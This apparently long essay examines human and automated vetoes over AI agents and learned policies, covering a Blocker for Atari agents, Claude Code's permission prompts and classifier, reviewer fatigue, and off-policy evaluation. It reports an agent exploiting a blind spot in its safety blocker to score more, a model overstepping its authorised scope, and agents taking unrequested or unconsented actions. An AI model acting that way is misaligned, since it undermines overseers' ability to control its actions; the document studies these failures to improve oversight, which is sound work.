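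Releasing an AI model means deciding on a whole policy, because the model will then act for many people in situations that nobody has reviewed. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. If OpenAI had released it and relied on users to approve single actions, each user would have had to notice every overstep separately. OpenAI could also keep offering its earlier models, which was a tolerable fallback. As with any veto, there is no record of what the release would have gained or lost.

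In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person check every action of software that was learning to play Atari games. The software used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, so it would normally have to cause a disaster before it could learn to avoid one. The researchers counted certain events in each game as disasters, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, the person watched every frame, blocked each disastrous move and substituted a safe one. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate these vetoes and took over from the person.

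In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden moves were easy to recognise, the software learned to play well without any disasters. In Road Runner it still died, but the rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. An early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the software found a place at the top of the screen where it could die without being blocked. Dying there let it repeat part of an easy level and score more points. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

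They also worked out how much human time this takes:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each disastrous one, and *N* is the number of disastrous examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, their product was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the software had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, disasters became so rare that ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with software that already avoided the zone this well, somebody would have had to watch it for 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game in which the dangerous ledges are hard to reach, they estimated at least a year.

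As the software improves, catching each mistake takes more human time. This is the effect of the shrinking *p* in the break-even condition, measured in hours. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method wouldn't scale to more complex environments as it stood, and suggested calling the person in only when the software approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation.

Later work has kept different parts of the scheme. Robotics researchers still let people step in, but mostly use the interventions to teach the robot a better policy and no longer expect to prevent every mistake. Some makers of AI agents have kept the program that blocks actions, although it may follow written rules instead of imitating one person's vetoes.

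A plan for one task is a compromise between the two extremes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer, approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they judge them well, because neither figure measures the share of bad plans or actions that users reject. A user may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind or wants to add a detail.

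Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started carrying it out. But approving a plan is useful only if the plan describes what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. If the agent meets an obstacle and improvises, a user who relies on the plan in this way hasn't approved what the agent does instead.

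It can also be unclear how much an approval covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a program that decides which actions to allow and which to block. When it let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history. The same problem arises if a buyer approves a plan to "stock up before the holiday" and the software signs a contract with a new supplier. A plan should therefore set limits on things like spending and suppliers, and anything beyond them should go back to the reviewer as a new proposal.

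If reviewers have to approve steps that are too small, they tend to disable the check. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Almost all of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

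If the unit is too large, audits reveal individual actions the reviewer would have refused had she seen them. She may also start to veto whole policies because of one bad detail. This raises *f*, because the chain then loses the policy's other improvements. If the software can remove the strawberries from a policy and keep the rest, she should be able to veto just that part.

### Consent or exception

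The choice between consent and exception matters most for proposals the buyer doesn't check. These are worth zero under consent and the average value of an unchecked proposal under exception, which is +2 in the shop example. Exception is therefore better for weeks when she is away, unless more than 25% of proposals are harmful, which makes the average negative.

If one bad proposal could ruin the chain, requiring the buyer's approval is safer, even if most proposals are good. The chain can also use both rules if it has a reasonably well-calibrated estimate of each proposal's quality. Proposals above a cut-off can then run unless the buyer objects, and the rest wait for her approval.

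Consent protects the chain from a reviewer who is absent, but not from one who says yes out of habit, so it isn't always the cautious option. Claude Code's permission prompts work by consent, and users approve 97% of them. If a reviewer approves without reading, *h* and *f* both fall to zero, as they would under exception if she had gone home. I think consent may even be worse in this respect when most proposals are fine, because the reviewer gets far more practice at clicking "yes" than "no".

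People seem to move away from consent as they gain experience or get busy, like the airline pilots in the survey. In a review of how companies manage the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic usage data showing that experienced users let more actions run automatically than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have switched from checking each action beforehand to supervising the agent as it works, rather than become careless. That is only safe if they can stop the agent in time and undo what it has done.

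If a chain wrongly chooses consent, proposals will pile up. The buyer will come back from a week's leave to a long queue and approve it all in one afternoon, when half the proposals are already out of date. If the chain wrongly chooses exception, a disproportionate share of harmful proposals will run at night, at weekends and during holidays. The chain can check for this by comparing the results of proposals from weeks when the buyer was working with those from weeks when she wasn't. If the results are about the same, her veto is probably adding little at any time.

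### How long the reviewer has

A deadline turns some reviews into absences. Suppose the orders have to go out on Monday morning, and the buyer gets through only 60% of the proposals by then. With her usual rates of *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.2, and leaving out the cost of review, the proposals bring on average:

| Rule | Review finished (60%) | Not finished (40%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | 2.76 | 0.80 | 3.56 |
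| Consent | 2.76 | 0 | 2.76 |

With enough time for every proposal, she would achieve 4.6 under either rule.

This assumes that the proposals she doesn't finish are no worse than the others. In practice, she probably gets through the routine ones quickly and is still puzzling over the odd ones when time runs out. Suppose 40% of the unfinished proposals are harmful, which leaves only about 7% among the finished ones. Consent then brings 4.12. Exception brings only 1.72, less than the 2 that the chain would get without a buyer, because it lets the riskier, unfinished proposals through at the deadline.

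One remedy is to let the buyer mark a proposal as "hold" so that it no longer runs by default when the time limit passes. This effectively switches the proposal from exception to consent. The chain then needs to track how often she does this, because if she holds every proposal, they will all need her consent again.

Extra review time also costs money. In the example, each additional ten percentage points of hit rate are worth €600 a week. If another day of review costs the chain more in late deliveries than the higher hit rate is worth, she should decide with the information she has. A week's delay might cost nothing for tinned soup and the entire value of the order for fresh fish, so a single deadline for all products would be wrong for most of them.

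Some tasks are too fast for a person to review actions as they happen. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person needs more than a tenth of a second to process one observation, and they had to slow down the games so that the overseer could keep up. Many tasks that take place entirely on a computer can also be slowed down, but then the software learns more slowly. For some environments, they suggested having the software block an action it considers unfamiliar and send it to a person to judge later. The person doesn't have to be available all the time, as long as the task can wait or continue without that action.

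The chain can judge whether its deadline is right by looking at when vetoes arrive. If most come in the last few minutes, and many reviews are still open when time runs out, the deadline is probably too short. If the buyer makes nearly all her decisions within an hour of opening a proposal, a three-day deadline mostly adds delay, during which proposals can go out of date.

### What happens after a veto

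The fallback has a value of zero by definition, but the chain can improve it. Suppose it improves its old ordering rule by €3,000 a week. A beneficial proposal then gains only €7,000 over the fallback, and a harmful one loses €33,000. A mistaken veto now loses less and a correct one saves more, although the buyer and the software have not changed. Running every proposal unchecked would now lose €1,000 on average, so without the buyer, the chain's best option is to keep the improved rule.

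After a veto, an AI agent can try a different action. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than get around the block. A mistaken veto therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task, which makes a strict check practical.

But repeated attempts also give harmful actions more chances to get through. If a check catches 89% of them and its mistakes are independent, at least one of three harmful attempts gets through 30% of the time. Anthropic limits this by stopping the agent and calling in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, the program ends. A chain whose software can revise and resubmit a vetoed policy needs a similar limit, or the buyer will eventually approve a version that is no better than the one she rejected.

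The reviewer could supply the fallback herself, for example by replacing a vetoed order with her own. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such corrections are in robotics. Eight people with experience controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks, and took over whenever they thought it was failing or making too little progress. The researchers scored each correction using an expert policy they had trained for the same task.

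The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from its goal than before. People's actions also delayed the task more during takeovers than during demonstrations, in which they did the whole task by hand. These results are surprisingly weak given that people chose when to step in, though the study was small and the scores rely on the expert policy's estimates.

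The participants tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed, although its latest action was no worse at those moments than at others. So they noticed real trouble, but were much less reliable at getting the robot out of it. This is a reason to let a reviewer stop a proposal without also having her decide what replaces it. If the old rule is better than what she would improvise, she should leave the replacement to the old rule.

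The study also suggests a weakness of vetoes before execution. Its participants relied on watching progress over time, which a reviewer can't do before the work starts. For long tasks, the chain could split a plan into stages and put a veto between them, so that the reviewer sees how each stage went before deciding on the next.

*Q-OIL* uses these findings to build a learning method that treats a correction as a hint about where to explore rather than as the right answer. In the researchers' tests, robots trained this way succeeded 10–50% more often than robots trained with other methods and needed about 30% less human effort.

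Where people can undo an action cheaply, they may not need a veto at all. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without any check, because the user can review and reverse the changes later. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals to extend this to other work, such as bundling an agent's actions into chunks that a person can reverse as a unit. In terms of the break-even condition, a good undo function reduces *L*, the loss from a harmful action, to little more than the cost of noticing it and pressing a button. (Somebody does have to notice it, and no button retrieves an email or a leaked password.)

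Reviewers' explanations for their approvals can reveal a bad fallback. If the buyer admits that she approves policies she distrusts because the old rule is even worse, her veto has little practical use. Hiring a more careful buyer won't fix this, but updating the old rule might.

### How many proposals to send

With unlimited attention, a reviewer could look at everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models one who gets tired. A guard program scores the risk of each of an AI agent's actions and refers those above a threshold to a reviewer, whose reliability depends on the number of actions ℓ she has already reviewed:

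$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - K)\bigr)$$

She makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity *K*. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it levels off at 20%. If the guard refers too few actions, dangerous ones run without anybody looking at them. If it refers too many, she waves them through. The simulation used 125 actions of a coding agent and found the safest share to refer for three capacities:

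| Capacity | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The general shape of the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Turan, who ran the simulation, chose the fatigue curve himself and didn't fit it to data from real people. The study also used language models rather than people to test how far reviewers agree on which actions are risky. The models played a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled only 45.

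The figures of 64% and 72% also depend on the unusual set of actions. Turan deliberately included many hard cases, and he labeled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing either human approval or outright blocking. Nearly everything a coding agent does on an ordinary day is harmless, so with a decent guard the safest share would presumably be far lower, and two thirds would be a poor target.

Referring one more proposal can make a reviewer less likely to catch problems in the others. Suppose a buyer reviews a batch of orders with a combined expected loss of 40 and catches 70% of it, or 28. Another order would add an expected loss of 0.2, an increase of 0.5%. If the extra work lowers her hit rate from 70% to 69.5%, a relative drop of about 0.7%, she catches only 27.94. Leaving aside false vetoes and the time she spends, the extra referral helps only if it raises the expected loss she reviews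 by a larger percentage than it lowers her hit rate. Routine proposals rarely pass this test once she is tired, because they add almost nothing to what she could catch.

In a test by Anthropic, real people did much worse than Turan's model assumes. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

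The testers also got worse with time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue might not explain the entire drop, because the people who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed from the others in other ways. But the low starting rate is a bigger problem than the decline. In the simulation, a fresh reviewer catches everything, so the task is to keep her fresh. If a fresh reviewer misses five out of six dangerous commands, sending her fewer prompts can't achieve much unless it also changes how she reads them.

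The study's numbers suggest that having a person check what the classifier lets through would help only slightly. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers refused six of those, or about 5%, compared with their overall hit rate of 13.6%. Together, the two checks would have caught 89.6% instead of 89%. As in the shop example, the two checks shared mistakes, and people mostly refused commands that the classifier would have blocked anyway.

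A rough estimate of the break-even condition also counts against users' vetoes. Users reject 3% of permission prompts, and since most prompts are harmless, *f* is probably close to 3%, which gives users a ratio *h*/*f* of about 4.5. Anthropic's earlier tests of the classifier give a ratio of about 200, because it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and does 100 times as much damage as a harmless action does good, the break-even ratio is about 10, so the classifier is worth having but the average user's veto isn't. These rates come from different groups and tasks, though, so they show only the rough size of the gap.

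This study calls for caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product and wanted to show that its new default was safe. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them. The classifier did worse on a harder test, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted during real work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

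The classifier also did better in real sessions, but this comparison is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and a language model did the grading. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that tiredness is only part of the problem. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so every refusal delays her own work. She also has to follow the agent's plan, tools and past steps while thinking about her own goal. They also apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to people who supervise AI agents. They recommend that companies rotate reviewers, slow the process down at important points and teach reviewers to recognise signs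 of fatigue. These proposals draw on research into automation and human attention, but the position paper doesn't test how much they would improve *h*.

The evidence so far favours referring only a few actions to a person, chosen by what is at stake. Claude Code's auto mode automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits the user can reverse. Everything else goes to the classifier, and the user hears about an action only if the agent keeps being blocked or decides to ask. Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's guidelines for AI agents list four reasons to require a human's approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. For the shop chain, approval might be required for orders above €50,000, contracts it can't cancel, quantities far outside the normal range, and anything the buyer has asked to see.

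The share of actions a person must approve can change as the software builds up a record. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements only once an agent has proved reliable, and deciding that requires a statistical test of how much evidence is enough. For a learning system, permission to act without approval should also expire when the policy changes substantially, because the record covers only the old policy's behavior.

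A chain can tell that it's referring too many proposals if the buyer decides faster and vetoes less as the day goes on, even though the proposals arrive in random order. Too few referrals are harder to spot because nobody reviews the proposals that aren't referred. The chain can include a small random sample of these in the buyer's reviews without telling her which ones they are. If she finds serious problems in the sample and they turn out to be real, the threshold for referral is too high.

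## Estimating a policy's quality from past records

The buyer, the automatic cut-off and the referral rule all need a quality estimate, and the easiest source is the chain's own archive, which holds years of orders and what each of them earned. But those orders followed the old policy. Off-policy evaluation uses only these records to estimate what the new policy would earn, before it places any orders.

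Suppose a shop places either a high or a low order each week. The old policy chose high at random 20% of the time, and the new one would choose high 80% of the time. The shop earned 12 on average in weeks with a high order and 9 in weeks with a low order. Under the old policy, it earned an average of 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.6 a week. Under the new one, it should earn 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 9 = 11.4, which gives the new policy a value of +1.8 relative to the old policy. Real policies choose among thousands of orders in millions of situations, so the chain needs a method that estimates this value without listing every case.

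### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling counts a record more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}$$

Here *n* is the number of records, *G* is the amount earned in a record, and each π is the chance that a policy picks action *a* in situation *s*. With one decision per record, a week with a high order gets the weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a week with a low order gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In 100 weeks with 20 high orders, the estimate is (20 × 4 × 12 + 80 × 0.25 × 9)/100 = 11.4, the correct value.

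The price is noise, because a few heavy records now determine most of the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

For the 100 weeks this is 10,000/325, or about 31, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as an average over 31 weeks of running the new policy.

If each record covers five weekly decisions, the weights multiply and the effective sample size drops to about 0.3% of the number of records, or about three for an archive of 1,000. The new policy would order high five times in a row 33% of the time, but the old policy does this only once in about 3,000 records, so an archive of 1,000 has a 73% chance of containing no such run. A record that does contain one gets a weight of 4⁵ = 1,024, which is more than the expected total weight of all 1,000 records. The estimate will therefore usually be too low and occasionally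 far too high.

One fix is to cap the weights. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, set the cap in proportion to the square root of the number of records, so the bias it causes disappears as records accumulate. If the cap for 1,000 records is 32, the runs of five high orders count for about 1% of the estimate instead of 33%. The cap would stop affecting them at about a million records. Another fix is to weight each week's earnings only by the decisions made up to that week. This generally reduces the noise, but Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method still has trouble with long tasks.

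Importance sampling also requires the chain to know, or at least estimate well, how likely the old policy was to choose each action. The old policy must sometimes have done whatever the new one would do. If it never ordered high, the weight would involve dividing by zero, and more records from that policy wouldn't help. A chain whose buyer has vetoed every unusual policy for years will have no records of unusual orders to use in evaluating the next one.

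### Working backwards from the last week

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the weights. It starts with the last week and averages what the records earned for each situation and order size. Then it moves back a week, adds the estimated value of the situation that followed, and averages again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for problems small enough to fit in a table:

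$$\hat Q_t(s,a) = \frac{1}{n_t(s,a)} \sum_{i:\, s_{it}=s,\; a_{it}=a} \left[r_{it} + \hat V_{t+1}(s_{i,t+1})\right], \qquad \hat V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,\hat Q_t(s,a)$$

The sum runs over the *n<sub>t</sub>*(*s*, *a*) records in which the shop was in situation *s* and took action *a* in week *t*. The symbol *r* is what the shop earned that week, and the value after the last week is zero. In larger problems, a neural network or another fitted model replaces the averages.

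The method can combine records to evaluate a history that none of them contains, such as five high orders in a row. About 200 of every 1,000 records have a high order in any given week, which is plenty to estimate what high orders earn. If one week's order doesn't affect the next, the noise adds up over the weeks instead of multiplying, and the effective sample size stays near 31%.

In return, the description of each situation has to include everything that affects what happens next. If the records don't show whether a shop's cold store is full, the method will average together situations where it is full and situations where it isn't. The fitted model must also be able to represent the true values. If the new policy often reaches situations that the records barely cover, the model will extrapolate, and there will be no exploding weights to reveal it.

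The doubly robust estimator uses the fitted values as a first guess and the weighted records to correct it. For one decision:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\bigl(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Suppose the fitted model predicts that high orders earn 10 when they actually earn 12. The model alone would give an estimate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. But the 20 high weeks each earned 2 more than the model predicted, and with a weight of 4 they add 20 × 4 × 2/100 = 1.6, which brings the estimate to the correct 11.4. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right, but it fails if both are wrong. If the chain also believed that the old policy had ordered high 40% of the time, the weight would be 2 and the estimate would be only 10.6.

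None of these methods is best for every task. Deshmukh and colleagues compared them on three simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps and found that fitted Q evaluation was the least accurate on all three. Among the standard methods, the doubly robust estimator was the most accurate on two tasks and step-by-step importance sampling was the most accurate on the third.

### A lower bound instead of a best guess

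The buyer can't tell from an estimate of +1.8 whether the true value might be negative. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a way to compute a lower bound that the new policy's true result exceeds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Under the deployment rule in a companion paper, the new policy runs only if this bound is higher than the current policy's result.

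The simplest bound of this type comes from Hoeffding's inequality (Thomas and colleagues used a tighter one). If weighted earnings always lie between 0 and *b*, then with confidence 1 − δ the true result is at least

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a week always earns between 0 and 20, so *b* is 4 × 20 = 80. With 1,000 one-week records, the 95% margin is 3.1 and the bound is 8.3. This is below the old policy's 9.6, so the old policy stays. With 10,000 records, the bound rises to 10.4 and the new policy runs. Proving the same improvement with this inequality would take about 190 million five-week records. Wang and colleagues also describe bounds based on importance sampling as often too conservative.

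If its assumptions hold, the rule keeps the hit rate *h* at 95% or above, but it doesn't limit the false-veto rate *f*. With 1,000 records, it would almost always reject the example policy, at a cost of €1,800 a week. If we loosely treat confidence as a probability, requiring 95% makes sense when a harmful policy loses 19 times what a beneficial one gains. In the original shop example, where the ratio is three, 75% would be enough.

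Recent work tries to get narrower intervals from the same records. Mandyam and colleagues add synthetic records from a generative model, a program that learns to produce histories resembling real ones. One of their two methods estimates a policy's average result:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde G_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(w_j G_j - \bar G_j\right)$$

The first term is the average earnings in *N* synthetic histories under the new policy. The second corrects the generator's bias using *m* real records that the generator wasn't trained on. It compares each record's weighted earnings with $\bar G_j$, the average earnings in synthetic histories that start from the same situation. The researchers then swap the two halves of the data, average the two results, and compute an interval from their variance.

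If every record began in the same situation, the synthetic averages in the formula would cancel out and leave ordinary importance sampling. Synthetic data can therefore reduce the noise from different starting points, but not the noise from extreme weights.

Their other method gives an interval for one starting situation, such as a shop that begins the week nearly out of stock. It pairs real histories with synthetic ones from the same start and uses the spread of the differences in their earnings as the margin. Exact matches are rare, so it pools similar situations, and the guaranteed coverage falls short of the stated level by an error term. If "similar" means within a distance of 0.1, each additional feature in the description of a situation multiplies part of that term by about 32, and offsetting this would take 1,000 times as many records.

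In tests on inventory management, robotics and medical data, Mandyam and colleagues report that their intervals covered the true values and were no wider than those from real data alone. The guarantee for the average result holds only as the number of records becomes very large, and their theory doesn't account for the bias from capping weights.

Wang and colleagues start from fitted Q evaluation instead. They use the archive to estimate how often each action leads to each next situation, generate many artificial archives from these estimates, and recompute the policy's value in each. The spread of the results gives the interval. This method can use fragments of histories, whereas the usual approach resamples complete ones. In simulations of two small tasks, their intervals were tighter in most settings. The method works only for problems that fit in a table, and its guarantee also applies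 only in the limit of many records.

### Policies that are easier to evaluate

The chain could also train its software to produce policies whose results are easier to predict. Deshmukh and colleagues add a penalty for evaluation error to the usual training objective:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(V_\pi(s) - \hat V(s)\bigr)^2\right]$$

*J* is the policy's average result, the squared term is the gap between its true and estimated value in each starting situation, and β sets how much weight that gap gets. The estimate comes from running the policy briefly in a few fixed scenarios. A neural network uses the results to predict how the policy would do elsewhere.

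They prove that with a fixed evaluator, raising β can never improve the policy's average result. The software may avoid a good policy because the evaluator can't predict it. When they trained the evaluator alongside the policy, most of this loss disappeared. In the three robot tasks, average results were between 99.9% and 105.2% of those from ordinary training. The average error in the value estimates was 13.9 in one task, compared with 35.3 for the best standard method, and 4.2 compared with 5.3 in another. In the third, the doubly robust estimator was still slightly better.

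The method learns by running draft policies in the environment where the final one will work, so a chain that wants to veto policies before they act would need a good simulator or would have to let the drafts place real orders. The buyer's check is also somewhat less independent, because the software has trained its policy to suit the evaluator whose estimate she reads. The method was tested only in simulations, so it's unclear how badly such a policy and its evaluator could err together in a real shop.

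### What the records leave out

All these intervals measure only noise, so they can be narrow around the wrong number. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that economists usually work with records in which people's choices are related to unrecorded factors, while reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had a simulator in which they could try any action. A chain working from its archive has the same problem as the economists.

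Suppose the old orders weren't random. In 10% of weeks there is a local festival, which the shop managers know about but isn't in the records, and they always order high. In another 10% of weeks they order high for no particular reason. A high order earns 16 in a festival week and 8 in an ordinary one, so high weeks still average 12. Low orders in ordinary weeks still earn 9. The records look the same as before, so every method above still gives an estimate of 11.4 for the new policy.

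But the new policy doesn't account for festivals either, and orders high in 80% of all weeks. If a low order in a festival week would earn 10, the policy earns 8.86, and the apparent gain of €1,800 a week is actually a loss of €740. This is confounding, where something influences both the choice and the result, and the estimate attributes the result to the choice. A larger archive only makes the chain more confident of the wrong answer. The managers' private knowledge is a good reason to let them change the software's orders, but it also makes the records of those changes misleading. Asking them to log a reason for each change would help.

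The surest remedy is to make some choices at random. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, did this at Pinterest, where software decides how to rank the images each user sees. For 1.25% of requests, the system picked one of 49 ranking settings at random from a range the company considered safe. To evaluate a new policy, they averaged the results of the requests where the random choice matched the one the policy would have made. Only about 2% of the randomized requests match, but Pinterest has a great many of them.

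They scored 25 versions of a policy this way and ran three of them on live traffic for two weeks. The predicted changes in how often users saved a Pin were +2.77%, +1.46% and +0.31%, and the actual ones were +2.26%, +1.35% and +0.66%. In a second experiment, which chose the version by type of user, the least active group did much worse than predicted:

| Version | Predicted change in saves | Actual change |
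|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +4.87% | +1.70% |
| Balanced | +3.12% | −1.42% |
| Favours views of related Pins | +0.70% | −2.44% |

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 for this group, which they count as strong agreement. The estimates ranked the versions correctly, but there were only three, so this is weak evidence. To decide on a veto, the buyer needs to know which versions beat the fallback, and on saves the estimates got this wrong for two of the three.

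### An improvement that disappeared

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, put an apparently successful medical policy through a long series of checks. The data came from a registry of 129,033 stroke admissions at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after April 2018, when new guidelines had changed how doctors prescribed. Software learned to choose among six drug treatments to prevent further strokes, and Rhee compared its policy with what the doctors had done. (It broke clinical rules in 6% of cases, and an automatic filter replaced those choices.)

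The measure of success was mainly the patient's disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee rescaled it so that one point, the smallest difference that matters clinically, equals 0.167. The new policy was 0.0069 better than the doctors under fitted Q evaluation, with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first three days, the lead grew to 0.0101 and the p-value fell to 0.0002. That lead is only 6% of one point, but the result could have been mistaken for solid evidence that the software prescribed better than the doctors.

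Importance sampling was useless here because the effective sample size was only 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was about 10¹⁵. Each patient had only two decisions, but doctors rarely chose some treatments, so a policy that favours those treatments gets extreme weights. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from fitted Q evaluation by 0.055, eight times the supposed improvement.

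The values that the software learned during training were a worse guide to a policy's quality. In about 450 training runs, they were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q evaluation. A reviewer who sees only these values could therefore mistake a negligible gain for a dramatic one.

Rhee suspected that the three-month outcome mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, he predicted each patient's outcome from information that excluded treatment, and replaced the outcome with its difference from the prediction. He did the same for early deterioration, and repeated the main test with outcomes after one year:

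| Outcome used | Estimated lead over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Three months, with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Three months, adjusted | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Three months adjusted, penalty unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
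| One year, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

Adjusting the three-month outcome turned the most impressive result negative. Two analyses that didn't use reinforcement learning also raised doubts about the treatments' benefits. In a comparison of patients with and without a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, the adjustment removed 75% of the drug's apparent benefit, and 90% among patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. Rhee found no significant reduction in repeat strokes caused by blocked arteries for any treatment he compared.

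A standard check for hidden confounding, the E-value, had missed the problem because it tests only for unrecorded factors, and illness on arrival was in the records. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the lead of 0.0101 it was 18.37, which looks very reassuring but depends heavily on the assumptions used. Rhee had to improvise a conversion to compute it, and other reasonable assumptions give 36 or 302.

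Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that the outcome measure partly reflects how severe a patient's condition was. This explanation is less certain than the finding that the software's lead was fragile. A prediction based on a patient's condition at arrival is the same whichever treatment follows, so subtracting it should lower the software's and the doctors' scores equally and, with perfect estimation, leave the gap between the same two policies unchanged. The gap could have changed here because the fitted values were too rough, or because the software learned a different policy for each version of the outcome. The adjusted version also dropped separate terms for death and very good recovery.

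The checks removed the evidence for a lead, but they don't prove that the true lead is zero. The interval after full adjustment still includes the original 0.0069, and Rhee estimates that the adjustment may have removed up to 27% of any real benefit. Any remaining lead is too small to matter much to a patient.

Rhee turned the experience into a checklist. Researchers who follow it report fitted Q evaluation, require an effective sample size of at least 10%, test for unrecorded confounders, adjust the outcome for prognosis, try a different kind of analysis, and check whether results hold across subgroups. He applied it to three well-known papers that had claimed improvements of 10% to 32% over doctors' decisions, and none had reported fitted Q evaluation. This omission doesn't show that their claims are false. Nobody has yet validated the checklist on other data.

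### Letting an expert veto the estimate

Someone who knows the business can often spot a bad record that statistics can't. Gottesman and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, proposed showing experts the records that most influence an estimate. The influence of a record is how much the estimate would change without it:

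$$I_i = \hat V - \hat V_{-i}$$

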